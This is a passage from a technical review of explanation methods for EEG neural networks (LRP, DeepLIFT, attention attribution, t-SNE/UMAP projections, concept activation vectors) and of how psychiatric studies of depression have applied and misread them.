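Other activation functions break the equivalence. EEGNet, as Lawhern and colleagues designed it, uses the exponential linear unit (ELU), which levels off towards −1 for negative totals. LRP in effect multiplies by the neuron's output divided by its total, while the gradient uses the slope. For the ELU at a total of −1, these are 0.63 and 0.37. The difference is much larger for the logistic function near a total of 0, because its output there is about one half. At a total of 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found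 that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps with this function, and suspected that such large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few inputs.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which was designed to avoid these failures. DeepLIFT runs the network on the segment and on a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then divides the difference in output among the input features, giving each a score. As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

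For a weighted sum, each input gets its weight times its change. For an activation function, the standard rule, called Rescale, divides the change in output by the change in input. These ratios multiply along a path through the network as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough. In the two-electrode example with reference (0, 0), the hidden neuron's total falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. Each electrode gets 0.5, the same score as under integrated gradients.

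DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU neuron with a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, input times gradient assigns 0 to both the input and the bias. At an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but input times gradient assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns 0.1 to the input.

Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT with a zero reference is identical to the epsilon rule if the network has no biases and its activation functions output 0 at 0. EEGNet's convolutions have no biases and its ELU activation outputs 0 at 0, but the network doesn't fully meet these conditions because batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the signals between layers, introduces constants.

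The choice of reference can also remove a channel from the map. With reference (0, 0), the two channels of the neuron in the table score 2 and −1, as under the basic rule. With reference (1, 1), the neuron's reference output is 0 and the channels score 1 and 0. The subtracted channel scores 0 because its input equals its reference value. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. A psychiatric study might use healthy controls and average over many of them, as DeepSHAP does with its reference set.

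A second version of DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. It averages the effect of the positive changes with and without the negative ones, then does the same for the negative changes. For the same neuron with reference (0, 0), this gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5. For min(x₁, x₂), the Rescale rule assigns all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel divides it equally between the two.

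Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT depends on how a network is wired and not only on what it computes. Their example can be written as two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the version of LRP they tested can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule avoids this problem when the biases keep their share of the relevance, because it then reduces to input times gradient, which depends only on the function.

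### What the sign means

Positive relevance means that an input raised the chosen score, and negative relevance means that it lowered it. The sign does not show whether the voltage was positive or whether brain activity was stronger than usual. It can be read as evidence for or against a diagnosis only if a score of 0 is neutral. Bach and colleagues therefore subtract 0.5 from probabilities. More often, researchers start from the class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* did. Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend this, because DeepLIFT scores, like gradients, become misleading when a probability is close to 1.

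Many classifiers have one output score per class, and LRP produces a separate map for each, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes. These maps can mislead when there are only two classes. Suppose T4 adds 3 to the "depressed" score and 4 to the "healthy" score. T4 is red on the map for "depressed", but it shifts the decision towards "healthy" because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the mean contribution over all classes, which leaves −0.5 for "depressed" and +0.5 for "healthy". Explaining the difference between the two scores works equally well.

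If a network has a single output score, positive for patients and negative for controls, negative relevance supports a control classification but opposes a patient one. Averaging signed maps over both groups mixes these two meanings. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, averaged over all test segments and obtained maps that were nearly identical across retrained networks, except that some had every sign reversed. A possible reason is that conservation makes the scores in an average map sum to roughly the average output, which may fall just above zero in one network and just below it in another. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues interpreted the absolute values instead, though averaging patients and controls separately would have kept the signs.

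### The first use on EEG

Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to EEG, in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*. Five of their ten subjects imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and the other five the left or right hand. The network was small, with one layer of 500 neurons followed by two outputs. Its input was the envelope (the slowly changing strength) of the 9–13 Hz rhythm from 1 to 4 seconds after the cue, so the maps concern the rhythm's strength at each electrode and moment, not the raw voltage.

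The comparison method was common spatial patterns (CSP) followed by a linear classifier. CSP finds weighted sums of channels whose power differs most between two classes. The network did worse than CSP in eight of the ten subjects and averaged 75 percent accuracy against 82 percent for CSP, although the abstract describes the accuracies as comparable. Training the network on the four other subjects in the same data set, instead of on the subject's own data, raised its accuracy in four people and lowered it in six.

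Sturm and colleagues used the basic rule and show, for one subject, that the average relevance map for each class closely resembles the scalp pattern from CSP, with the strongest values over the motor areas. Unlike CSP, LRP also gives a map for a single trial, or even a single moment. In trials that the network misclassified or classified with low confidence, relevance also appeared at the back and front of the head, which they tentatively attribute to visual activity and eye movements. They judged the resemblance by eye, in a subject whose trials the network classified with 94 percent accuracy, and did not test whether altering the electrode signals changed the output. The result is evidence that the maps are plausible in a task with well-known brain signals. Researchers have since used relevance maps for depression and ADHD, where no such agreed pattern exists.

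### Attention layers

Most EEG foundation models are transformers, which contain attention layers. An attention layer compares each patch of signal with all the others, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the patches' contents. Both the weights and the contents depend on the EEG, so the layer multiplies two varying quantities, and the rules for weighted sums do not determine how to divide the product's relevance between them.

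Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. Input times gradient assigns 2 to each factor, so the total doubles to 4. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that the method fails to conserve total relevance both in attention and in layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread. It proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that the content gets all the relevance. The map then shows what a patch contributed once the network attended to it, but not which signals directed attention there.

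Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give each factor half, here 1 and 1. The half that belongs to the attention weights continues back through the softmax by the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ rⱼ),

where xᵢ is a comparison score, sᵢ the weight that the softmax makes of it, and rᵢ the relevance arriving at that weight. This step does not conserve relevance strictly. A softmax produces equal weights even when all scores are 0, and Achtibat and colleagues let a bias term absorb the part that the scores cannot account for. In layer normalisation, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged, as *XAI for Transformers* had proposed.

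Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps by removing parts of the input, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse order, and measuring the area between the two output curves. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the older remedy 2.53. Adding the gamma rule, which AttnLRP also used on images, raised the older remedy's score to 6.06, so nearly all of the improvement came from that rule rather than from the new treatment of attention. On a language model classifying film reviews, where neither method used the gamma rule, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and the older remedy 1.72.

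Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues applied AttnLRP to LaBraM, a foundation model with 12 attention layers that takes EEG in one-second patches. They combined it with the gamma rule (γ = 0.25) in the early convolutions and the squared-weight rule at the input. They tested one network trained to distinguish left from right hand movements, real or imagined, by replacing channels in order of relevance over ten steps and measuring how far the output moved away from the original decision. The average shift was 0.80 with LRP, 0.34 with input times gradient and 0.05 with a random order. Since LRP and input times gradient differ in every layer, the test cannot show whether the attention rules or the convolution rules made the difference.

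*Revisiting LRP* criticises existing LRP methods for transformers because they ignore positional encodings, the codes that mark each patch's position. LaBraM adds two learned codes to every patch, one for its electrode and one for its time. Relevance assigned to these codes does not reach the voltages, so a head map built from the voltages alone omits it. Since each electrode has its own code, researchers could report the code's relevance alongside that of the electrode's signal.

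## Projecting a network's internal representations into two dimensions

A latent projection, unlike an attribution map, shows how a network arranges many segments relative to one another. Researchers record the activations of one layer for each segment, and these numbers form the segment's embedding. If the layer has 200 neurons, each segment is a point in a 200-dimensional latent space. A projection method then places the points on a plane, and researchers colour them by diagnosis, age or another property.

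Guetschel, Ahmadi and Tangermann (2024), in *Review of Deep Representation Learning Techniques for Brain-Computer Interfaces and Recommendations*, examined 81 studies of EEG embeddings and found that only a few looked into what the embeddings contained. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, mention that researchers can use a latent space to find the layer at which the classes begin to separate, but note that such techniques often lack a theoretical framework.

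### Which activations to plot

Researchers usually project the activations of a classifier's last hidden layer. The output layer computes a weighted sum of these activations for each class, so training pushes the last hidden layer to separate the diagnoses.

An autoencoder is trained without diagnostic labels. Its encoder compresses an EEG segment into a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the segment from that list. Training reduces the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed voltages. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the bottleneck values close to a standard normal distribution. More than a third of the studies that Guetschel and colleagues reviewed used autoencoders. A separate classifier can also use the bottleneck values as inputs. *Toward interpretable schizophrenia detection from EEG using autoencoder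 and EfficientNet* (2025) combined an autoencoder with boosted decision trees and reported 95.3 percent accuracy in five-fold cross-validation.

A foundation model produces a list of numbers for each patch of signal, and these lists have to be merged into one embedding per segment. LaBraM and CBraMod average over the patches to get 200 numbers. REVE uses an average with learned weights, which gives 512 numbers in its base version. Researchers can leave the pretrained network frozen or fine-tune it on the diagnoses first. They should report which they did, because fine-tuning makes the embeddings depend on the labels.

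### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance. If h is an embedding, h̄ the average embedding, and u₁ and u₂ the two directions, the point's coordinates are

y = (u₁ · (h − h̄), u₂ · (h − h̄)).

Unless its axes are rescaled, a PCA plot never places two points farther apart than they are in the full latent space, so groups separated by a gap in the plot are also separated in the full space. But the plot's two directions may account for only a small part of the variance, and patients and controls may differ along a direction that the plot doesn't show.

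The method t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries instead to keep neighbours together. It turns the distances dᵢⱼ from segment i to all others into affinities that sum to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all segments except i. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the software adjusts the width σᵢ for each segment until the affinities match it. The affinity of a pair is then

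pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

for n segments. On the plane, where segment i has position yᵢ, the corresponding quantity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different points. The software moves the points to reduce

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities. A pair with a high p placed far apart adds a lot to this sum, while a pair with a low p placed close together adds little. The sum usually has many local minima, so different starting positions can give different plots. The axes have no meaning.

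UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each segment to its nearest neighbours with the weights

exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and then looks for an arrangement that keeps strongly linked points close. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, treat t-SNE and UMAP as members of one family, since both reduce the mismatch between similarities in the original space and similarities on the plane. Unlike PCA, neither has a fixed formula for where a given embedding goes, because each position depends on all the other points.

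### What researchers infer from the plots

Researchers most often infer from these projections that the classes are separable. *PRiSE-EEG* (2026) describes "separable clusters" for Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy controls in a t-SNE plot of a foundation model's final classification features. *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) reports reasonably distinct clusters for Alzheimer's disease and controls from two other models, though one model mixed people with frontotemporal dementia in with them. Some researchers instead infer an order, as in *ALFEE* (2025), which describes recordings made during neutral emotion as lying between those for positive and negative emotion.

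Psychiatric researchers could similarly interpret separate clusters within the patient group as subtypes, or a gradual change of colour across the plot as a difference in severity. Both interpretations are attractive for depression, a label that probably covers several conditions.

*CoMET* (2025) found that classes looked well separated in data sets where its model was accurate and overlapped where it was not. Both theory and experiment give reasons to doubt that this pattern always holds. If it did, the plot would add little to the reported accuracy.

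### Different data, same t-SNE plot

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the strength of clustering in a data set cannot be inferred from its t-SNE plot. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's solutions unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), the addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The affinities are therefore unchanged for any σᵢ, so the software selects the same widths and t-SNE minimises the same function.

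To measure how strongly data are clustered, Bergam and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all points. It approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and is about 0 when there is hardly any separation.

Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. Now add 1,000 to the squared distances, which turns 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009:

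| | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 1,000 to the squared distances | 31.64 | 31.76 | 0.004 |

In the second data set, a segment is almost as far from its own cluster as from the other one, yet t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both data sets.

The plot is partly right about the second data set, because members of a cluster are still slightly closer to each other than to outsiders, and adding a constant never changes the order of the distances. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the property may even be useful, since independent noise spread over very many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect subtracts it. A t-SNE plot can therefore reveal faint groups without showing that they are faint. The strength of the grouping matters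 for a claim about diagnosis, because a difference of 0.4 percent in distance is unlikely to help classify a new person.

Bergam and colleagues review earlier theorems guaranteeing that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as clusters in a t-SNE plot. However, clusters in a plot do not guarantee that the data contain well-separated clusters. When they made small changes to 200 points that were all equally far apart, keeping the squared distances within about 1 percent of each other, they obtained strikingly different plots. They also drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and a t-SNE plot showed both groups. After they added a single point at the overall average, which became the nearest neighbour of most other points, the plot no longer showed the groups. PCA showed the two groups with and without the added point.

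t-SNE plots also don't show outliers reliably. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large data set, no t-SNE solution can place one point farther from the others than about 3.3 times their width. In financial data with 50 fraudulent cases among 5,050, PCA kept most of the fraudulent cases apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones. A recording with a faulty electrode could similarly end up in the middle of a diagnostic cluster.

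Many researchers reduce the embeddings with PCA before they run t-SNE. *PRiSE-EEG*, for example, reduced them to 40 dimensions. Bergam and colleagues found that after this step, data sets with very different silhouette scores no longer gave identical plots, but the plots were still similar.

### What is known about UMAP

Bergam and colleagues tested UMAP only in experiments. They used measurements of 2,638 single cells to build an impostor data set with distances in the same order but hardly any separation between clusters. UMAP drew much the same clusters for both data sets, although it put them in different positions. It was as unstable as t-SNE on points that were nearly equally far apart, but adding a single point disturbed its output less than it disturbed t-SNE's.

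The clusters may have survived because UMAP's weights depend on dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance, leaves the weights unchanged. For example, increasing a within-group distance from 1 to 101 and a between-group distance from 3 to 103 does not change the weights but lowers the silhouette score from 0.67 to 0.02. UMAP is therefore no safer than t-SNE for measuring how strongly groups differ.

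Liu and colleagues describe two further distortions in these methods. Groups that overlap in the original space can appear as separate clusters, because the methods push points with mixed membership towards one cluster or the other. Small clusters can also form in data that have none, especially in t-SNE at low perplexity. In a psychiatric study, the first distortion would hide the people whose EEG lies between patients and controls, and the second could produce apparent subtypes. Liu and colleagues provide two scores for detecting unreliable points. One measures how far a point jumps when its embedding changes moderately, and the other measures how sensitive it is to a tiny change.

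### A test with artificial EEG

In *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks*, Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues (2026) compared UMAP plots with classifiers on artificial EEG, for which they knew the true difference between the groups. They simulated four stages from health to Alzheimer's dementia in two data sets. In one, the alpha rhythm slowed from 12 Hz in the healthy group to 11, 9.5 and 8 Hz. In the other, alpha stayed at 10 Hz while a faster rhythm, near the beta-gamma border, slowed from 32 to 31, 29.5 and 28 Hz. Each artificial person contributed 500 two-second segments with 19 channels. They trained the networks on 40 people per group and reported results from 10 others per group.

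Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues trained three autoencoders with bottlenecks of different sizes: a recurrent variational one (LSTMVAE), a convolutional variational one (VAEEG), and one with attention layers and no penalty on the shape of its latent space (Transformer). They also computed embeddings with REVE, without training it further. To find out what the embeddings contained, they trained a small neural network to predict the group from the full embedding, where chance accuracy was 25 percent.

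| Model | Alpha slowing, from the full embedding | Beta/gamma slowing, from the full embedding | UMAP plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVAE | detected with bottlenecks above about 50 numbers | needed at least 100 numbers | at 50 numbers, groups visible for alpha only |
| VAEEG | detected, but less well as the bottleneck grew | not detected at any size | at 50 numbers, groups visible for alpha only |
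| Transformer | detected with high accuracy | needed at least 100 numbers | at 50 numbers, no structure, even for alpha |
| REVE, base version | nearly perfect | 94.4 percent | at 512 numbers, structure visible for beta/gamma |

For the two variational autoencoders, the plots of the 50-number representations agreed with the classifiers. In the alpha data, the healthy group overlapped with the next stage, and the third stage overlapped with dementia. Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues attribute both overlaps to the closeness of the alpha peaks. This explanation fits the first pair, whose peaks were 1 Hz apart. But the peaks of the last two stages were 1.5 Hz apart, as were those of the two middle stages, so the plot did not simply reproduce the true spacing.

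The agreement did not hold for the Transformer, where a classifier could recover the groups from the embeddings but UMAP showed no structure. Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues suggest that the missing penalty left the latent space informative but disorganised, or that UMAP could not capture its structure. Whatever the cause, a plot without clusters does not show that the embeddings lack information about the groups.

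Autoencoders struggle with faster rhythms largely because of their training goal. Mean squared error gives most weight to the strongest parts of a signal, and EEG power falls with frequency. Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues tested this with mixtures of ten sine waves from 5 to 50 Hz. When the amplitude fell as 1/f^0.75, which gives the 50 Hz wave about 1/32 of the power of the 5 Hz wave, all three autoencoders learned the slow waves first. When all amplitudes were equal, only the recurrent one did. The simulated beta/gamma rhythm was as strong as alpha, whereas real fast rhythms are much weaker, so the problem is probably worse in real EEG. A small autoencoder could therefore lose the beta band, the only one in which Heitmann and colleagues found a pooled difference between patients with depression and controls.

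Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues then analyzed eyes-closed recordings from more than 940 healthy volunteers in the Barcelona Brain Health Initiative, a long-term study of people aged 40 to 65. In UMAP plots of embeddings from LSTMVAE and REVE, a segment's position clearly followed its relative alpha power, the share of its power in the alpha band. Theta and beta showed much less structure. In REVE's plot, the beta pattern appeared to be the reverse of the alpha pattern, perhaps partly because a larger share for one band leaves less for the others.

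The plots showed no relation to age, sex or score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, but the embeddings may still contain this information. Each point represented one two-second window, and Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues caution that clinically relevant EEG measures are usually averages over a whole recording. They recommend combining each person's embeddings before trying to predict such traits. The cohort was also healthy and middle-aged, so cognitive scores probably varied little. In psychiatric studies too, the most visible pattern in a latent projection may reflect only how much alpha activity each segment contains, which changes when a person opens their eyes or becomes drowsy.

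### Layers trained on the diagnosis

A plot of a classifier's last hidden layer will usually show two groups if the points come from the training data, because training moves patients and controls apart in that layer. A network large enough to memorise its training segments would produce two separate clusters even if participants had been labelled as patients or controls at random.

Fine-tuning a foundation model has a similar effect. In *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of dementia recordings from their model, INCEPT, before and after fine-tuning, and found that the distances between diagnostic groups grew. Such an increase would be evidence that the network had learned something general if it appeared in people outside the training set, but fine-tuning is designed to produce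 it in the training data.

The projection itself can also use the labels. Partial least squares, a relative of PCA, chooses directions that vary together with the diagnosis. When the representation has more dimensions than there are people in the dataset, it can find a direction that separates almost any two groups.

### Segments from one person

EEG embeddings contain a lot of information about a person's identity. In Dou and colleagues' t-SNE plots, segments from the same person tended to form compact clusters. *EEG Foundation Models for BCI Learn Diverse Features of Electrophysiology* (2025) found visible differences between participants in the embeddings of a model without fine-tuning, as well as clusters of segments recorded with the eyes closed.

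Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in the full latent space. They applied LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE to four data sets, on mental arithmetic, sleep deprivation, Alzheimer's disease and stress. For each of the 12 combinations, they calculated what fraction of the variance lay between people:

f = Σ nₛ ‖h̄ₛ − h̄‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²,

where nₛ is the number of segments from person s and h̄ₛ their average embedding. The fraction was 13 to 89 times as large as in random data of the same shape. Fine-tuning raised it in all 12 cases, by 10 to 63 percentage points.

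They repeated the calculation with labels instead of people. Fine-tuning raised the share of variance between labels by 0.6 to 8.4 points for mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, which have established EEG markers. For stress and sleep deprivation, which have none, the change ranged from −1.9 to +0.8 points. The data sets did not include depression or schizophrenia, but neither has an established marker, so the results for stress are probably the better guide to these disorders.

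Clusters of segments from the same person are easy to mistake for diagnostic clusters because all of a person's segments normally have the same diagnosis. A plot of 20 people with 200 segments each, coloured by diagnosis, may show 20 single-colour patches. It looks like 4,000 independent observations that agree with the diagnosis, although there are only 20. If several patients' patches happen to lie side by side, the plot will seem to show a patient region. Even if the diagnosis were unrelated to the EEG, the difference between the two group averages would account for about 1/19, or 5 percent, of the variance between 20 people.

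Removing people's identity from the embeddings also removes the diagnosis when each person has only one label, because the difference between patients and controls is then itself a difference between people. Lin and colleagues removed identity by deleting the directions along which people's averages differ. This improved predictions in mental arithmetic, where each person contributed segments of both classes.

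### Checks in the full latent space

The most important check is to plot people who were not in the training or fine-tuning data. The same plot should then be repeated, coloured in turn by diagnosis, person, recording site, age, medication and alpha power. If site explains the clusters as well as diagnosis does, the plot cannot distinguish the effect of one from that of the other. Plotting one point per person, averaged over segments, shows the sample size more accurately.

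Claims about separation should rest on the full latent space rather than its two-dimensional projection. Dou and colleagues used their t-SNE plots only as illustrations and compared distances between the original embeddings. The distances were smallest within a person, larger between people with the same diagnosis and largest between people with different diagnoses. It would also help to shuffle the diagnoses among people, keeping each person's segments together, to see how often chance produces an equally large difference.

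A simple classifier fitted to the embeddings gives an accuracy score that is easier to interpret than a projection, but it must be tested on new people. A weighted sum of 200 numbers can almost always divide 140 people perfectly into any two groups, so high accuracy on the people used for fitting is not evidence that the embeddings distinguish the groups. Dou and colleagues fitted such a classifier to INCEPT's frozen embeddings of 64 people with or without depression and reported 95.5 percent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two groups. They give a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five random seeds, which describes the variation between runs, not between samples of people.

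Another approach is to calculate an upper limit on the error. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, did this for MRI rather than EEG. They trained an autoencoder on brain scans of 818 people, from healthy volunteers to patients with Alzheimer's disease, and projected its latent space with PCA, partial least squares, t-SNE and UMAP. They then fitted linear classifiers and added to the observed error a term for how easily such classifiers overfit. They accept a group difference only if this worst-case estimate is still below the error expected by chance. The method is conservative, but its criterion does not depend on how the plot looks.

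Even a successful classifier shows only that the embedding contains information, not that the network uses it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested this distinction with 63 conventional EEG measures, such as band power, in three foundation models and five tasks, including depression, for a total of 945 combinations. In 847 of them, a weighted sum of activations could predict the measure. The researchers then deleted the directions related to each measure and let the rest of the network run as before. Performance fell reliably in 648 of these cases, but deletion had no reliable effect in the other 199. The figure of 648 probably overstates how many separate measures matter, because many are correlated and deleting one partly deletes others. Similarly, a latent projection coloured by alpha power shows that alpha is present in the embedding, but not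 whether the diagnosis depends on it.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers use concept activation vectors to test whether a network's output responds to a direction in latent space that represents a named concept. They choose examples of the concept, such as segments with eye movements, and a set of random segments. They then train a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

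The next step measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇g(a) · v,

where a is the layer's activation for segment x and g is the part of the network that turns it into the class score. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the share of segments from the class for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards the concept raises the "depressed" score in 80 of 100 patient segments, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means no consistent direction.

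Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) were the first to use the method on EEG, in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*. They used a version of BENDR, an early foundation model, that keeps the convolutions but leaves out the pretrained transformer layers. They trained one classifier to detect seizures, with 73 percent balanced accuracy, and another to tell left from right fist movements, real or imagined, with 83 percent. For each concept, they compared the scores with those of 50 random concepts and corrected for the number of tests.

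For seizures, Madsen and colleagues defined concepts from expert-labelled recordings. Two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge raised the seizure score in nearly all of the five layers tested, while spike-and-wave patterns raised it only in the first.

For fist movements, the concepts were based on anatomy. Each consisted of windows of resting EEG in which the estimated alpha power of one cortical area deviated most from its usual level. The concept for the right sensorimotor cortex raised the score for "left fist" in all five layers, while the concept for the left sensorimotor cortex lowered it or had no significant effect. The concepts for the primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side. These results agree with the known control of each hand by the opposite half of the brain. But each concept included both increases and decreases in alpha power, so the results do not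 show whether the network associates movement with an increase or a decrease.

Madsen and colleagues did not study a psychiatric diagnosis, but their method would suit questions that a head map cannot settle, such as whether higher beta power raises the "depressed" score. But the TCAV score measures only how often the effect is positive, not how large it is. Its meaning also depends on the examples used to define the concept. If the high-beta segments come mostly from people with tense jaw muscles, the vector will partly represent muscle activity.

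Naming a direction or unit after a concept also requires a fair comparison. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the alpha band from the EEG changed the units' activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. But removing alpha also changes the signal far more, so this ratio is not enough to show that any units are devoted to alpha. When Cao and colleagues matched the size of the two changes to the signal, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of 27 combinations of model, data set and layer, removing alpha no longer had the larger effect.

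## What explanation studies have reported for depression, schizophrenia and other diagnoses

Until recently, few EEG studies explained their models. In November 2021, a literature search for *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* found 5,951 papers on EEG and neural networks, of which only 33 used an explanation method. Explainable classifiers for depression now include *E-MDD* and the one in *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* (Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues, 2026). Most of the psychiatric studies have fewer than 100 participants, and they differ in so many ways that their maps are hard to compare.

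### Depression

Antidepressants can alter the EEG, so a network may learn to recognise treatment instead of illness. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation Approach for Diagnosis of Drug-Naïve Men* (Yi, Shim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing 40 men with depression who had never taken medication for it with 41 healthy men of similar age. Most of the patients were very severely depressed. The researchers recorded 62 EEG channels for three to five minutes while the men rested with their eyes closed. The network was a Shallow ConvNet, which has one convolutional layer that filters over time and another that combines electrodes. They held out one man at a time for testing, trained on 64 of the others and validated on the remaining 16. The network classified all 81 men correctly.

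They then compared each channel's average LRP relevance between the groups, without stating which LRP rule they used. Patients had higher relevance at FCz and Oz and lower relevance at FC2 and CPz, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.030. But 62 tests at the 0.05 level produce about three such results by chance, and Yi and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0008, which none of the four channels reached. FCz and FC2 are neighbours that record much the same signal, so the opposite differences at these channels could simply reflect how the network combines them.

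Yi and colleagues also tested whether the network would stay accurate with fewer channels. In each round they ranked the channels by relevance in the validation group, retrained the network on the highest-ranked ones and tested it on the held-out man. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with 25 channels and above 90 percent with five, but fell below 80 percent with fewer than four. A few high-relevance channels were therefore sufficient for the task, but the study did not compare them with randomly chosen channels, so it does not show that selecting by relevance is better than chance. Because volume conduction spreads each source over many electrodes, five random channels might do nearly as well.

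The small sets of selected channels lay mostly in the left parieto-occipital area, at the back of the head. Yi and colleagues say that these sets closely match the four channels where relevance differed between the groups, but only one of the four, Oz, is close to that area.

Ellis and colleagues used a public data set from Malaysia, with 19 channels from 30 patients and 28 controls. They do not mention medication. They split the data by person in ten rounds and trained a convolutional network on 25-second segments. Balanced accuracy, apparently counted by segment, averaged 76 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points across rounds. Each round tested only about six people. They explained the network from the best round, which made no errors on its test data, so their maps describe a network selected for its performance on those few people.

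Under a positive-only LRP rule, F7, C3, Cz and C4 had high relevance for both groups, while O1 and O2 had very little. Ellis and colleagues then removed one frequency band from one channel at a time and measured how the relevance changed. For patients, delta mattered at most electrodes, especially frontal ones. For controls, theta and low gamma stood out. They note that an earlier study had found reduced delta activity in depression, but their own analysis cannot show whether patients have more or less of it. Yi and colleagues nevertheless cite Ellis and colleagues' study as having quantified reduced delta in patients.

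Ellis and colleagues used the same procedure to look for interactions between electrodes, counting one if, for example, removing a band at Fp1 changed the relevance of P4. They reported that frontal electrodes such as Fp1, Fp2 and F4 interacted with most others in controls but not in patients, and interpreted this as an effect of depression on frontal connectivity.

However, Ellis and colleagues had rescaled the relevance so that all channels summed to 1, which can create apparent interactions. For example, if three channels have relevance 2, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If removing a band halves the first channel's relevance and leaves the others unchanged, all three shares become 0.33. The second and third channels seem to have gained importance, although the network uses them as before. Unscaled relevance would avoid this problem. They also did not test the interactions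 for statistical significance, but planned to do so in future work. Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues later called for combining explanations across many trained models, because training is partly random (*Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, 2024).

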